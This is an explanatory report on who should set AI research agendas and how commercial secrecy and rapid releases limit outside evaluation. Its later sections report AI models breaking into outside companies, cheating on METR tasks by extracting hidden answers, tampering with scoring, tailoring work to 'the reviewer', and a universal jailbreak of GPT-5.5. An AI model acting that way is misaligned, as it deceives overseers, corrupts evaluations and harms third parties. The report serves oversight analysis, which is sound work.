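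Kitcher calls people with the money to support research "paymasters", and considers an argument often made on their behalf. The argument is that companies must respond to what people want in order to sell what they develop, so the public gets its way without a vote. Kitcher gives several reasons to doubt this. Companies respond to the wishes people have now, which may differ from what they would want if they knew more. A small group scattered across the population may not be worth serving if the technology is expensive to start. Sellers also often find it more profitable to change customers' wishes than to satisfy them.

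Kitcher adds that early neglect can become permanent. Suppose that before the contraceptive pill existed, most women would have preferred a pill for men, but researchers ignored them and developed one for women. Even if both kinds of research later received equal money, the women's pill would have a head start, and women might reasonably keep choosing it because it was cheaper and better tested. Their choices would look like approval, although nobody had offered them what they wanted. He doesn't claim that this is what happened. The same process could plausibly occur in AI, where the first method to attract customers also attracts the money for the next round of chips.

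Private owners also control what other people learn. In *Open Science for private Interests?*, the philosopher Manuela Fernández Pinto describes how intellectual property rights have let companies cover up results of research they funded, including results that mattered to the public, and restrict research by others. This undermines Friedman's division of labour, because voters and legislators need that information to set the limits.

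### The public

Kitcher thinks the public should have more say than it does, but he rejects the idea that science should follow majority opinion, which he calls "vulgar democracy". People often don't know what a line of research could achieve, so they would neglect basic questions and pour money into a few fashionable topics. His name for this is the tyranny of the ignorant. He proposes a different standard, well-ordered science, based on what a representative group of citizens would decide under ideal conditions:

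1. Scientists explain what each line of research might lead to, and the citizens revise their wishes in the light of it.
2. The citizens tell one another what they want and why. They treat everyone's needs as a real claim and draw up a common list of outcomes, with a weight for each. Where they can't agree, they vote.
3. Experts with nothing to gain estimate how likely each project is to produce those outcomes.
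4. An impartial arbitrator combines the weights with the probabilities and works out the best set of projects for each possible budget, within moral limits that the citizens have agreed.
5. The citizens choose a budget, and with it an agenda.

The fourth step is an expected-value calculation. Suppose the citizens give a cheap test for a common cancer a weight of 10 and an automated AI researcher a weight of 30. If the experts put the chances of success at 60% and 10% for the same money, multiplying weight by probability gives the test a score of 6 and the automated researcher a score of 3. The test ranks higher, though the citizens would prefer the automated researcher if both were certain to succeed.

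Nobody has to hold this discussion, and Kitcher suspects that holding it across a whole population would be an extraordinarily bad idea. Science is well ordered if its institutions, whatever they are, arrive at the agenda these citizens would have chosen. The argument for this standard starts from the premise that research should promote people's good. Kitcher adds that a person's good depends on what that person would want after reflection, and that a democracy should give everyone's wishes fair weight.

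Sceptics say that teaching people enough to judge research would either take far too long or fail to change their minds, in which case the result is vulgar democracy. Kitcher considers this the most powerful argument against him. He admits that he lacks the sociological evidence to refute it, but replies that nobody should assume failure before trying. This makes real experiments with citizens' panels important.

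In *Well-Ordered Science's Basic Problem*, Larroulet Philippi (2019) argues that nobody can know what the ideal citizens would decide, a difficulty that better teaching wouldn't remove. He compares them with the imaginary founders of a just society in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. Rawls's founders pick from a short list of principles without knowing their own place in the society, and philosophers still dispute what they would choose. Kitcher's citizens have to rank every possible research project while representing every interest. In his later work, Kitcher predicts that they would match research on each disease to the share of suffering it causes, leaving aside how easy it is to study. Larroulet Philippi points out that they might just as well favour the worst-off patients or devote equal effort to each disease. He argues that real panels can't settle the matter, because no real participants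 know so much or care so evenly about everyone else.

If he is right, nobody can use Kitcher's ideal to write a budget, but people can still use it to identify some failures. Larroulet Philippi himself cites Amartya Sen's point that people can recognise an improvement in justice without knowing what a perfectly just society looks like. By the same reasoning, they can tell that a decision made with no public representation would probably be fairer with some.

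Kitcher describes one such failure in the Human Genome Project. Its supporters told Congress about coming medical breakthroughs, and the public expected cures. Most of the scientists mainly hoped to understand biology better, and the likely first result was a flood of genetic tests for conditions doctors could do little about. Kitcher thinks well-informed citizens might have backed the project anyway. But because the public backed it expecting cures, scientists came under pressure to produce quick results, and few people prepared for genetic discrimination. A company that won support for automating AI research by promising medicines, when it mainly wanted to outpace its rivals, would create the same trouble.

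Other critics doubt the foundations of Kitcher's ideal. In *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science* (2013), Arnon Keren argues that neither Kitcher's own reasons nor the usual arguments for democracy give anyone a reason to adopt it. The philosopher Dale Jamieson, in *Science's Social Responsibility*, a 2002 review in Issues in Science and Technology, suspects Kitcher of assuming that a fair procedure will produce the results Kitcher favours. Jamieson sees nothing to stop the ideal citizens from giving up particle physics to fight ageing, or from adopting a policy that helps nearly everyone but leaves the poorest slightly worse off.

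Jamieson also asked how the ideal would work for privately sponsored research, and Fernández Pinto, in *Commercialization and the Limits of Well-Ordered Science*, argues that it has limits as a guide to commercial science. The first difficulty is whose representatives should decide. In 2001 Kitcher gave the vote to citizens of the society that supports the research, and asked them to listen to outsiders' needs first. The obvious defence of this, he wrote, is that the money ultimately belongs to those citizens. That defence doesn't work for Anthropic or OpenAI, which spend mostly private money. By 2011, according to Larroulet Philippi, Kitcher wanted every human perspective represented, including those of people not yet born. That version fits AI companies better, because it gives people a say based on how the research might affect them, whoever pays for it.

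### People exposed to the risk

The fourth position rests entirely on those effects. It comes from a theory of freedom that the philosopher Philip Pettit revived in the 1990s. Pettit's usual illustration is a slave with a kind master. The master never interferes, but he could do so whenever he liked, so the slave is not free. Rost turns the theory into a test for AI governance: no agent should have an uncontrolled capacity for arbitrary interference in other people's lives, and those people should be able to challenge, review and override the decisions that affect them. Applied to research, the argument would be:

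1. People are not free while someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does.
2. A company that alone decides whether to build AI capable of reshaping the economy, or of overpowering other people's defences, has that kind of power over them.
3. Such power stops being arbitrary only if the people subject to it can effectively contest its use.
4. They should therefore have a way to contest the research and, in serious cases, to stop it.

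This argument gives people grounds to object even to a company as safe as the imaginary Larkfield. The objection still applies if the founder is benevolent, because the first premise is about what someone could do, whatever they intend.

Criminal courts are a smaller example. Some American judges consult COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed this on condition that judges receive written warnings and don't let the score decide the sentence. The maker treats its method as a trade secret, so defendants can't inspect it, and Rost finds that they have no way to challenge it beyond a general appeal. He rates the arrangement "strained" on non-domination. The program also wrongly flagged Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants, which he counts as arbitrary interference. That is a separate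 complaint, because even a perfectly accurate program would fail on non-domination if nobody could question it.

Critics can attack the second premise by arguing that domination means imposing one's will on another person, which a company that might cause an accident isn't doing. Power over other people's livelihoods still fits the theory directly. Accidents fit it less well, but imposing a serious risk on people who haven't agreed to it is a familiar wrong whether or not it counts as domination.

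Giving everyone a literal veto would be unworkable. If one person in 100,000 objected to a project, a city of a million would produce ten vetoes. Anyone who used a veto would also hold power over everyone else, including patients whom the research might have cured. So the defensible version is a right to contest a project before an independent body that hears both sides, gives reasons and can halt the work. People need that hearing before the work begins if no later ruling could undo the harm, unlike a defendant, who can appeal after sentencing because a court can still release him.

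### Governments

One argument for letting governments choose is that some research could decide a war. Governments have authority over war and peace, which companies lack, as well as stronger defences against foreign spies and knowledge about their enemies that they can't share with a company. The United States applied this reasoning in 1946, when Congress gave a civilian commission ownership of the country's fissionable material and control over information about atomic weapons. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, extended it to AI in *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay in which he predicts a government project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He thinks it would be reckless to leave such a technology to start-ups whose security he considers too weak to keep China from stealing it.

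The atomic precedent also suggests that governments become less cautious when they feel threatened, which weakens the argument that they should choose because they would be more cautious. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, the commission's scientific advisers unanimously recommended against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. President Truman ordered the work to go ahead three months later, largely because he expected the Soviet Union to build one. Few people outside the government knew enough to take part in the debate.

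States can also use research for their own ends. Polanyi mentions that the Soviet Union stopped research in genetics for 25 years, and a government that controlled AI research could suppress findings it disliked or build tools for watching its citizens. The non-domination argument is stronger against an organisation that already has police and an army. Companies can also influence governments, if officials depend on them for expertise and come to see their interests as the nation's. Defenders of government control can reply that democratic governments answer to courts, elections and legislative committees cleared to see secrets, while a private company has few such checks. The security argument is therefore a good reason to let governments forbid dangerous work or insist on better protection, but a much weaker reason to let officials choose the methods and goals of research in general.

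### The less careful rival

People inside companies and governments often answer all these claims by arguing that if they hold back, a less careful company or a hostile country will develop the technology first, so restraint makes everyone less safe. Anthropic has explained its own existence in a similar way, saying that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier.

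The argument that a careful company should keep competing, because a more dangerous rival would otherwise take its place, holds only if the rival can take its place and is in fact more dangerous. It also leaves out the risk that competition adds by making both companies hurry. Suppose a careful company, working at its own pace, would have a 4% chance of causing a disaster, and its careless rival a 12% chance. If the careful company drops out, the risk is 12%. If it stays in, both hurry, and the figures rise to 8% and 16%. With an even chance of either finishing first, the overall risk is again 12%, so taking part has not reduced it. If hurrying added only two points to each figure, taking part would reduce the risk to 10%. Whether taking part reduces the risk therefore depends on how much competition speeds up both sides, and the companies are poorly placed to judge that impartially.

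Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this problem mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), where teams can skimp on safety to move faster. Adding teams could increase the danger, as could letting them know how far ahead or behind they were. This complicates any attempt to restore Polanyi's open exchange among AI companies, because publishing research may help rivals race as well as helping scientists coordinate. An outside body that received information in confidence would avoid part of this risk.

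Even if the argument is sound, it gives a company a reason not to stop alone, but no reason to oppose a rule that also binds its rivals. It doesn't show that the company has a right to choose, because a rival could make the same argument about it. A company that pushes ahead may also speed up its rivals by showing them what is possible. The argument is harder to answer when the rivals are countries, because no legislature can bind both sides. They would need an agreement and a way to check that each was keeping it.

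### When to decide

Whoever chooses must also decide when to act. Collingridge (1980) described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's development, nobody can predict its social effects. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is so embedded in the economy that changing it is slow and expensive. His example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution they would cause. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, attributes the later difficulty to groups that form around a technology and have an interest in keeping it going.

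Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem, and recommended choosing options that people can reverse or correct with little loss. This flexibility can be worth having even when it reduces a project's benefits. Suppose a project has an 80% chance of a benefit worth 20 and a 20% chance of a harm worth 100. Committing to it fully has an expected value of 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100, a loss of 4. Now suppose that keeping the project easy to stop reduces its value by 2, and that warning signs would let people stop it after a tenth of the harm. The expected value becomes 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 10 − 2, a gain of 12.

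For AI research, this suggests committing money and computing power in stages, and deciding beforehand which findings would halt the work. Frontier developers often do the opposite. Anthropic's computing contracts, for example, commit it years ahead. That puts the company in a worse position than Collingridge described, because the technology becomes hard to change while its effects are still unknown.

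His remedy also has limits. It only works if warning signs appear before the harm does, and a project that speeds up its own progress might leave little time between the two. If a discovery can't be undone, the time to intervene is before the work starts, when the evidence is weakest. Demanding proof of harm at that stage is in practice a decision to let the work go ahead.

### One project, five choosers

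Suppose a frontier developer is considering devoting a third of next year's research computing to a system that would design, run and interpret AI experiments with little human help. The proposal is plausible, since companies have already handed some of this work to their models.

A follower of Polanyi would ask whether outside scientists could see the results and build on them. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) expects this technology to let thousands of AI scientists work together on a single problem, and warns that it could concentrate scientific power. A thousand copies of one model directed by one company lack the independence of a thousand separate scientists. King also thinks human scientists are still better at picking important questions rather than merely tractable ones, and Polanyi believed that choosing problems was what scientists most needed to do for themselves.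 A follower of Polanyi could therefore welcome research tools that scientists everywhere can use but object to a closed system, even if the company's own researchers might well vote for it.

The owners would compare the expected profit with the profit from other uses of the chips and probably go ahead, especially if they believed a rival was doing the same. Under Friedman's argument, this would be acceptable as long as it was legal.

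Kitcher's citizens would compare the project with all other possible uses of its computing power and would want to hear from people whose work the project might replace. Nobody can say what they would decide, but they would at least ask why the change should come so soon.

People exposed to the consequences would want to be heard, before the money was spent, by someone with the power to refuse. They could object that the system might escape control, or that it might work perfectly and leave one company with more power than anyone should have. Better safety engineering could address only the first objection.

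A government concerned with security would first ask whether a foreign state could steal the system. Depending on how threatened it felt, it might then forbid the project, take it over or pay to speed it up.

None of the five positions supports letting a few executives decide in private and announce the decision later. All of them require someone outside management to learn the project's purpose, its rough scale and the conditions for stopping it before the company commits the money. Even the case for owners requires shareholders who know what they are paying for and legislators who know what they are permitting. The positions differ over who should be told. Polanyi's scientists need published results and the public needs plain explanations, while a government might accept a confidential file.

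All five could also accept a small first stage with a date for review. Polanyi thought outsiders could stop research but not steer it, and owners have their own reasons to prefer a project they can abandon cheaply. The serious disagreement would come at the review if the first stage had succeeded, because the owners would see a reason to spend more and those who had objected to the company's power would have a stronger case.

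## How commercial secrecy limits what outsiders learn

Information about a research project starts out in the company's own records, such as a memo stating the goal, a budget showing the project's share of computing power, and logs of what the models did. Suppose a company decides to spend a third of next year's research computing on automating AI research, and fifty employees can open the spreadsheet with that figure. Trade-secret law, employment contracts and internal rules on publishing all make it less likely that anyone else will see it. If an outside evaluator learns the figure, the evaluator's contract also makes it harder to share.

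Companies sometimes volunteer bad news. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic then reviewed its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) support a bill to license outside verifiers and argue that no independent institution would have discovered either failure. This slightly overstates the first case, because Hugging Face's security team had noticed the attack and could have reported it. The argument is stronger for Anthropic's incidents, which nobody detected at the time, and stronger still for research plans, because a plan has no victim who could notice it.

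### Trade secrets

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a US federal law, lets a company sue people who wrongly take or reveal its trade secrets. Almost any business or technical information can qualify if the company takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it is valuable because competitors don't know it and can't easily work it out. The company doesn't have to register anything, and protection lasts as long as the information stays secret. Code, training methods and even the results of failed experiments can qualify. The one-third figure might too, because rivals would learn from it where the company expects its next advance.

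A trade secret loses its legal protection once it is published. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 case about pesticide data, the US Supreme Court said a company also loses its rights if it tells the secret to people who have no duty to keep it. Companies therefore have a legal reason to make everyone who sees their records sign a confidentiality agreement, including researchers who only want to check a safety claim. The court added that the government may owe compensation if it publishes secrets it had promised to keep. xAI made a related argument in December 2025, when it sued California over a law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data.

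The act doesn't stop a company from publishing its own secrets or rivals from discovering them independently. Information that would merely embarrass the company has a weaker claim to protection, since a trade secret's value has to come from competitors not knowing it. But an employee would have to risk a lawsuit to find out whether a court would protect a particular piece of information. The act gives immunity to people who report a suspected violation of the law, in confidence, to a government official or a lawyer. Automating AI research is legal, so an employee who reported such a plan only because it seemed unwise couldn't count on that immunity.

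### What employees may say

Employment contracts usually include a promise of confidentiality, and a company can dismiss people who break it. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had gone further by asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI said that it had never taken anyone's shares back, and it released former employees from the promise.

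The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, assessed nine AI companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026) and asked whether any agreements could deter staff from disclosing risks. One company said its confidentiality clauses could restrict some public statements but not reports to managers or regulators. Another said it had no such restrictions. These are the companies' own descriptions, and the institute criticises Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement despite having a reasonable whistleblowing policy on paper.

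The survey also included a question about which concerns each company's whistleblowing policy covers, with five options: breaches of the law, breaches of the company's safety framework, other credible safety concerns, pressure to compromise on safety, and misleading statements about AI. None of these covers the concern of an employee who believes that a project is safe, legal and honestly described, but that nobody should be doing it.

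### Which papers come out

Researchers used to expect to publish most of their work, but several companies have since tightened their rules. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before publishing. Current and former researchers told the newspaper that the company had held back a paper unfavorable to its Gemini models. DeepMind replied that it still published hundreds of papers a year.

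The Information reported in October 2025 that managers at Meta had begun to require an extra review of papers from FAIR, the company's long-established research laboratory, which angered some of its staff. Two months later, Wired reported that OpenAI had become more reluctant to release research on the economic harm AI might do. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left OpenAI in September 2025, had told colleagues that his team was drifting from rigorous analysis towards advocacy. OpenAI disputed this and said it had widened the scope of its economic research.

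Most of this evidence comes from unnamed or departing employees, who may have had disagreements with managers. But the accounts describe two motives for withholding research. Embargoing a training method keeps it from rivals, while holding back an unflattering comparison or a gloomy economic forecast protects the company's reputation. The same reviewers can withhold papers for either reason, and outsiders who never see a paper can't tell which reason applied.

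### Evaluators' contracts

An outside evaluator can see things that never appear in a paper, but usually only after signing a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators may publish freely if they test a model after its release. Results from before release fall under the agreement, and evaluators need the company's approval to publish them. OpenAI also publishes excerpts or summaries of evaluators' findings in its system cards. It has the "final say" there, but shows evaluators the summaries first so that they can check the facts. OpenAI had described nearly the same terms in the institute's 2025 survey. Google DeepMind also publishes its own summaries and has the final say over them.

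Some of the secrecy comes from evaluators rather than companies. OpenAI said that some evaluators prefer to keep their full findings private, including the American and British government institutes that test its models for hacking and biological risks. A report on how to get round a model's safeguards against helping someone make a pathogen would be dangerous no matter who published it.

In June 2026, METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol under terms that it described in unusual detail. OpenAI gave METR the finished model, a version without the usual safeguards, access to the model's raw chain of thought, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text of the evaluation.

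METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, for instance, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

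| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model wouldn't make fully automated AI research possible, based partly on the long-term trend in AI abilities and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The evaluator therefore had to rely partly on the company's own evidence to answer the question most relevant to OpenAI's research agenda.

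METR says it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the reviewers would look only for confidential material, and that it changed no conclusions because of the review. It also says OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and for that reason it tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR still defends the arrangement, arguing that companies will share more technical detail if they know it will stay confidential, and that both sides can try out methods before anyone makes them compulsory.

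Letting companies block reports can mislead the public even if every published report is accurate. Suppose evaluators carry out ten reviews, three are alarming, and companies block two of those three. Readers see one alarming report out of eight and conclude that the rate is about 12%, when it is 30%. Nothing suggests that OpenAI blocked a METR report. But readers can't rule out missing reports unless evaluators are at least allowed to announce when they begin a review and when a company blocks its publication.

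### The FrontierMath case

Secrecy can also conceal who is paying for a test. In November 2024, the research institute Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems written by dozens of mathematicians. Existing models solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored about 25%. Around the same time, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had supported the benchmark's creation.

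Many of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's involvement. In January 2025, a contractor who had worked for Epoch complained publicly, and more details emerged. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and had access to most of the problems and solutions. It had agreed only verbally not to train its models on them. Epoch was preparing a separate set whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't see. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, said that the contract had prevented Epoch from revealing the partnership until around o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder to be open with its contributors.

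No evidence has emerged that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, and Epoch's lead mathematician said he personally believed the score was genuine. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%. OpenAI's earlier figure came from a different version of the model, run with more computing power on a different selection of problems, so the gap doesn't prove cheating. But the secrecy misled readers in December, who took the score as the result of an independent test because they didn't know OpenAI had access to the answers. The mathematicians also lost the chance to refuse, and several later said they might not have contributed had they known.

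Payment is less of a problem when it is public. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it pays its evaluators regardless of their conclusions. OpenAI listed METR and the two government institutes as having no financial ties to it. It left Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular off that list but said they had no governance ties to it. Readers can take these relationships into account when reading the evaluators' reports, which outsiders could not do with FrontierMath.

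### What reaches the public

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose, using 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each. Of the indicators, 34 cover what goes into a model, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover its use. Two researchers scored every indicator separately, agreed 89% of the time, and then discussed their disagreements. Seven companies prepared their own reports, and the researchers searched public sources for the other six, which included Anthropic and xAI. All the companies could correct their scores, and these corrections raised the average by almost 10 points.

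The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The 2024 and 2025 averages aren't directly comparable, because 55 of the 2025 indicators were new, only nine were unchanged, and the group of companies was different. The fall in the number of companies that agreed to submit reports, from 14 in 2024 to seven in 2025, is better evidence that companies have become less open. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

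The table shows the percentage of available points that six of the companies earned on selected topics.

| Topic | Anthropic | Google | Meta | OpenAI | xAI | IBM | Average of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the company obtained its data | 25 | 33 | 33 | 8 | 0 | 100 | 31 |
| Size and make-up of the data | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 15 |
| Computing power | 0 | 11 | 22 | 0 | 11 | 100 | 26 |
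| Risks | 60 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 0 | 100 | 32 |
| Rules for users | 100 | 80 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 80 | 69 |

IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, each earned every point for computing power, and without them the average drops to 12%. Google's single point was for disclosing that it used its own computers. According to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI earned one point on the first 29 indicators, for naming its web crawler and explaining how to block it. It did not disclose how it divided computing power among the teams working on its model, which is information similar to the figure in the imaginary spreadsheet. DeepSeek, IBM and Writer all disclosed how they divided theirs.

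Anthropic and OpenAI each earned 60% of the points on risks and none on computing power. They disclosed a fair amount about whether their models were safe but almost nothing about the resources that would show what they had chosen to work on. Measures of openness can therefore give very different impressions. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a B+ for information sharing, but it based that grade on indicators such as published rules for a model's behaviour, voluntary commitments and incident reporting.

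None of the Transparency Index's 100 indicators covers how a company uses a model in its own research before releasing it. The indicators on "internal" products cover products the company itself sells or runs. Seven of the 13 companies described the stages of a release, but Google, for example, said only that it may start by testing a model internally. The Future of Life Institute does ask about internal use, and one company replied that its staff were using a model widely before outside evaluators had finished testing it.

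Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, and that companies keep quiet about computing power because they see it as a competitive advantage. They also argue that secrecy is largely a choice, since IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing what went into its model. But IBM had less to lose, because it put the cost of its model at about $10 million and its customers are businesses that want to know where the data came from. Its example doesn't show that a company competing at the frontier could publish the same information without much commercial harm.

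### Reasons for secrecy

Some secrets deserve protection. In 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers while secretly working with companies in China, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. A thief with a model's weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards. Publishing a working method of bypassing those safeguards would help criminals sooner than it would help researchers. Disclosing training methods can also help rivals catch up and make a race more dangerous. OpenAI cited both competition and safety when it left GPT-4's size, hardware, training compute and data out of its March 2023 technical report on the model.

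Secrecy about methods may not last long. OpenAI introduced o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and published little about the training. By January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a comparable model and a description of its own method. OpenAI's secrecy gained it about four months, but DeepSeek's paper helped laboratories around the world do similar work almost at once.

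The reasons for secrecy don't apply equally to everything in a company's records. A thief or a hacker gains nothing from learning that a third of research computing goes to automation, or what result would make the company stop. A rival might gain something, since the figure could prompt it to move its own staff and chips. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, describe disclosure as a collective action problem. A company may fear competitors, regulators or bad publicity if it alone publishes measures of how far AI has automated its research, but none would be singled out if all of them published on the same terms. Without such figures, outsiders have to guess from indirect signs, which the report describes as far less reliable.

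Companies can disclose some information even about their security. Eight of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index described their measures against model theft well enough to earn the point. They included Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason to withhold other information.

### Tiered disclosure

The usual compromise is tiered disclosure, in which the public gets a summary and a trusted party sees the details. The trusted party might be a regulator, an evaluator such as METR, or one of the licensed verifiers that Freedman and Hadfield propose. This party checks the summary against the company's records and keeps the details confidential.

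A confidential audit works well for checking a specific promise, such as OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its secured computing power to one safety team. An auditor could have examined the company's records and published only whether the team was on course to get its share. Rivals would have learned almost nothing about OpenAI's total capacity.

Tiered disclosure works less well when people disagree about what a company should do. An auditor can confirm that a third of research computing goes to automation, but has no special authority to decide whether that is too much. If the figure stays confidential, outsiders can't debate it. Tiered disclosure can therefore answer whether the research is safe while keeping the choice of research agenda out of public debate. Companies could reduce this problem by publishing their goals, approximate shares of computing power and conditions for stopping, and reserving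 only methods and exact figures for the trusted party.

The public also has to trust that the confidential recipient will act. In the United States, for example, supervisors examine banks in confidence, and banks may not publish their own ratings. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Depositors couldn't see them, and the Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that supervisors had not made the bank fix its problems quickly enough. Publishing the findings might have started a run on the bank sooner, but secrecy also kept outsiders from pressing the supervisors to do more.

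An evaluator who depends on a company for future access has another reason to be lenient, and a small group of experts can all miss the same problem. The public complaint that drew attention to OpenAI's role in FrontierMath came from a contractor, not from the people who had negotiated the agreement. Keeping details within a small group excludes critics like this contractor.

Contracts could limit these problems without making training methods public. They could give the trusted party the right to publish its overall conclusion without the company's approval, to say that the company's summary is misleading, and to list the kinds of information it has withheld and why. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised evaluators the same access as an employee, so their contracts will need to settle the same points. Contracts could also set a time limit on secrecy. If rivals can reproduce a training method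 in four months, a company would lose little by publishing how it divided its computing power last year, although by then it would already have spent the money.

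## How fast release cycles limit outside checking

Even an evaluator with full access to a company's records needs time to study them. Frontier developers now release models every few weeks, while a thorough outside review can take months. Evaluators must therefore either examine less or finish after the company has moved on to its next model.

### How long outsiders have had

Testers had about six months with GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023, according to an April 2025 report in the Financial Times. One of them told the newspaper that testers found some dangerous abilities only after two months. Some testers had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025.

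METR had somewhat longer, testing earlier checkpoints of o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, over 15 days, according to OpenAI's system card for the two models. In one task, which rewarded the model for speeding up a computation, METR caught o3 tampering with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts. But METR warned that it had worked "in a relatively short time" and had given the models only simple supporting software, as quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. It expected that more effort would produce higher scores, so the results of a hurried test are best treated as a minimum.

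Experts at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. A universal jailbreak is a general method of getting round a model's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every serious hacking jailbreak they had verified. The institute could not properly test that version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Lack of time may not have been the only reason, but a later release date would have let the institute try again.

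Across the industry, some evaluators get no access before release, some get less than a week, and a few get more than 20 working days. With longer access, they can design their own tests and repeat the ones that go wrong, but the company can't sell its nearly finished model in the meantime.

Some kinds of review take weeks even when the company does most of the work. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI asked outsiders to check its testing methods instead of repeating the tests, and this alone took several weeks, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation into why a model misbehaved could take weeks or months. Mother Jones reports that in November 2026, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception,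 announced that it would work inside OpenAI for four months.

### How many models one team can review

The time between releases limits how many models outsiders can review thoroughly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Opus 5 on 24 July, Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Opus 5.5 on 22 September. By this report's own calculation, the gaps were 45, 39 and 21 days, an average of 35.

Suppose a review takes *r* days, releases come every *i* days, and *n* teams each review one model at a time. Over a long period, the share of models they can review is at most

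min(1, *n* × *i* / *r*)

where "min" keeps the answer from going above 100%. One team that needs 120 days, about as long as Apollo's stay at OpenAI, can cover 35/120 of the models, or about 29%.

| Length of each review | One team | Two teams | Four teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days (METR's work on o3) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 60 days | 58% | 100% | 100% |
| 120 days | 29% | 58% | 100% |
| 180 days | 19% | 39% | 78% |

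Outsiders can keep up with every model if they accept reviews as short as METR's in 2025. For longer reviews, the number of qualified teams matters as much as their speed.

The calculation assumes that all reviews take equally long, that teams never sit idle and that each team works only on Anthropic's models. A team that also covered a second company with equally frequent releases would review about 15% of the two companies' models. The calculation also relies on only three gaps between releases, which is a small sample. If Anthropic normally released a model every 21 days, a single team would review less than 18% of its models.

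The formula also counts reviews that finish after release. A team would have had to start a 120-day review by 25 May to finish it before Opus 5.5 came out. None of the four models was public by then, and there may not have been a finished Opus 5.5 to test.

Evaluators could reuse part of each review if successive models were similar. Suppose three-quarters carried over, so that each later model took 30 days to review. One team could then keep pace with a release every 35 days, but only after completing the first full review. A team that began with Fable 5 on 9 June would finish on 7 October, with three more models waiting. It would gain only five days on each new release, so it would need about 630 days to clear the backlog, unless it skipped to the newest model and left the others unreviewed.

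Carrying over findings from the last model is also risky, because evaluators would have to rely on the company to tell them what has changed. The company's description may not include a flaw introduced during training.

### What a test of the finished model misses

Much can go wrong in training before there is a finished model to test, as Anthropic found in 2026. In February, its engineers noticed that Mythos Preview, then in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks that had never mentioned one. The model had learned to tailor its work to whoever might be scoring it. The engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint, discarded three days of training and changed the tasks. An outsider who tested only the released model would not have seen the problem or the fix.

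By that spring, Anthropic was producing training environments, the simulated settings in which a model attempts tasks, faster than it could vet them. It also found that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised a model's chain of thought, which could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. In April it stopped all changes to these environments for about a month, and found problems in more than 10% of those it was using. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated checks.

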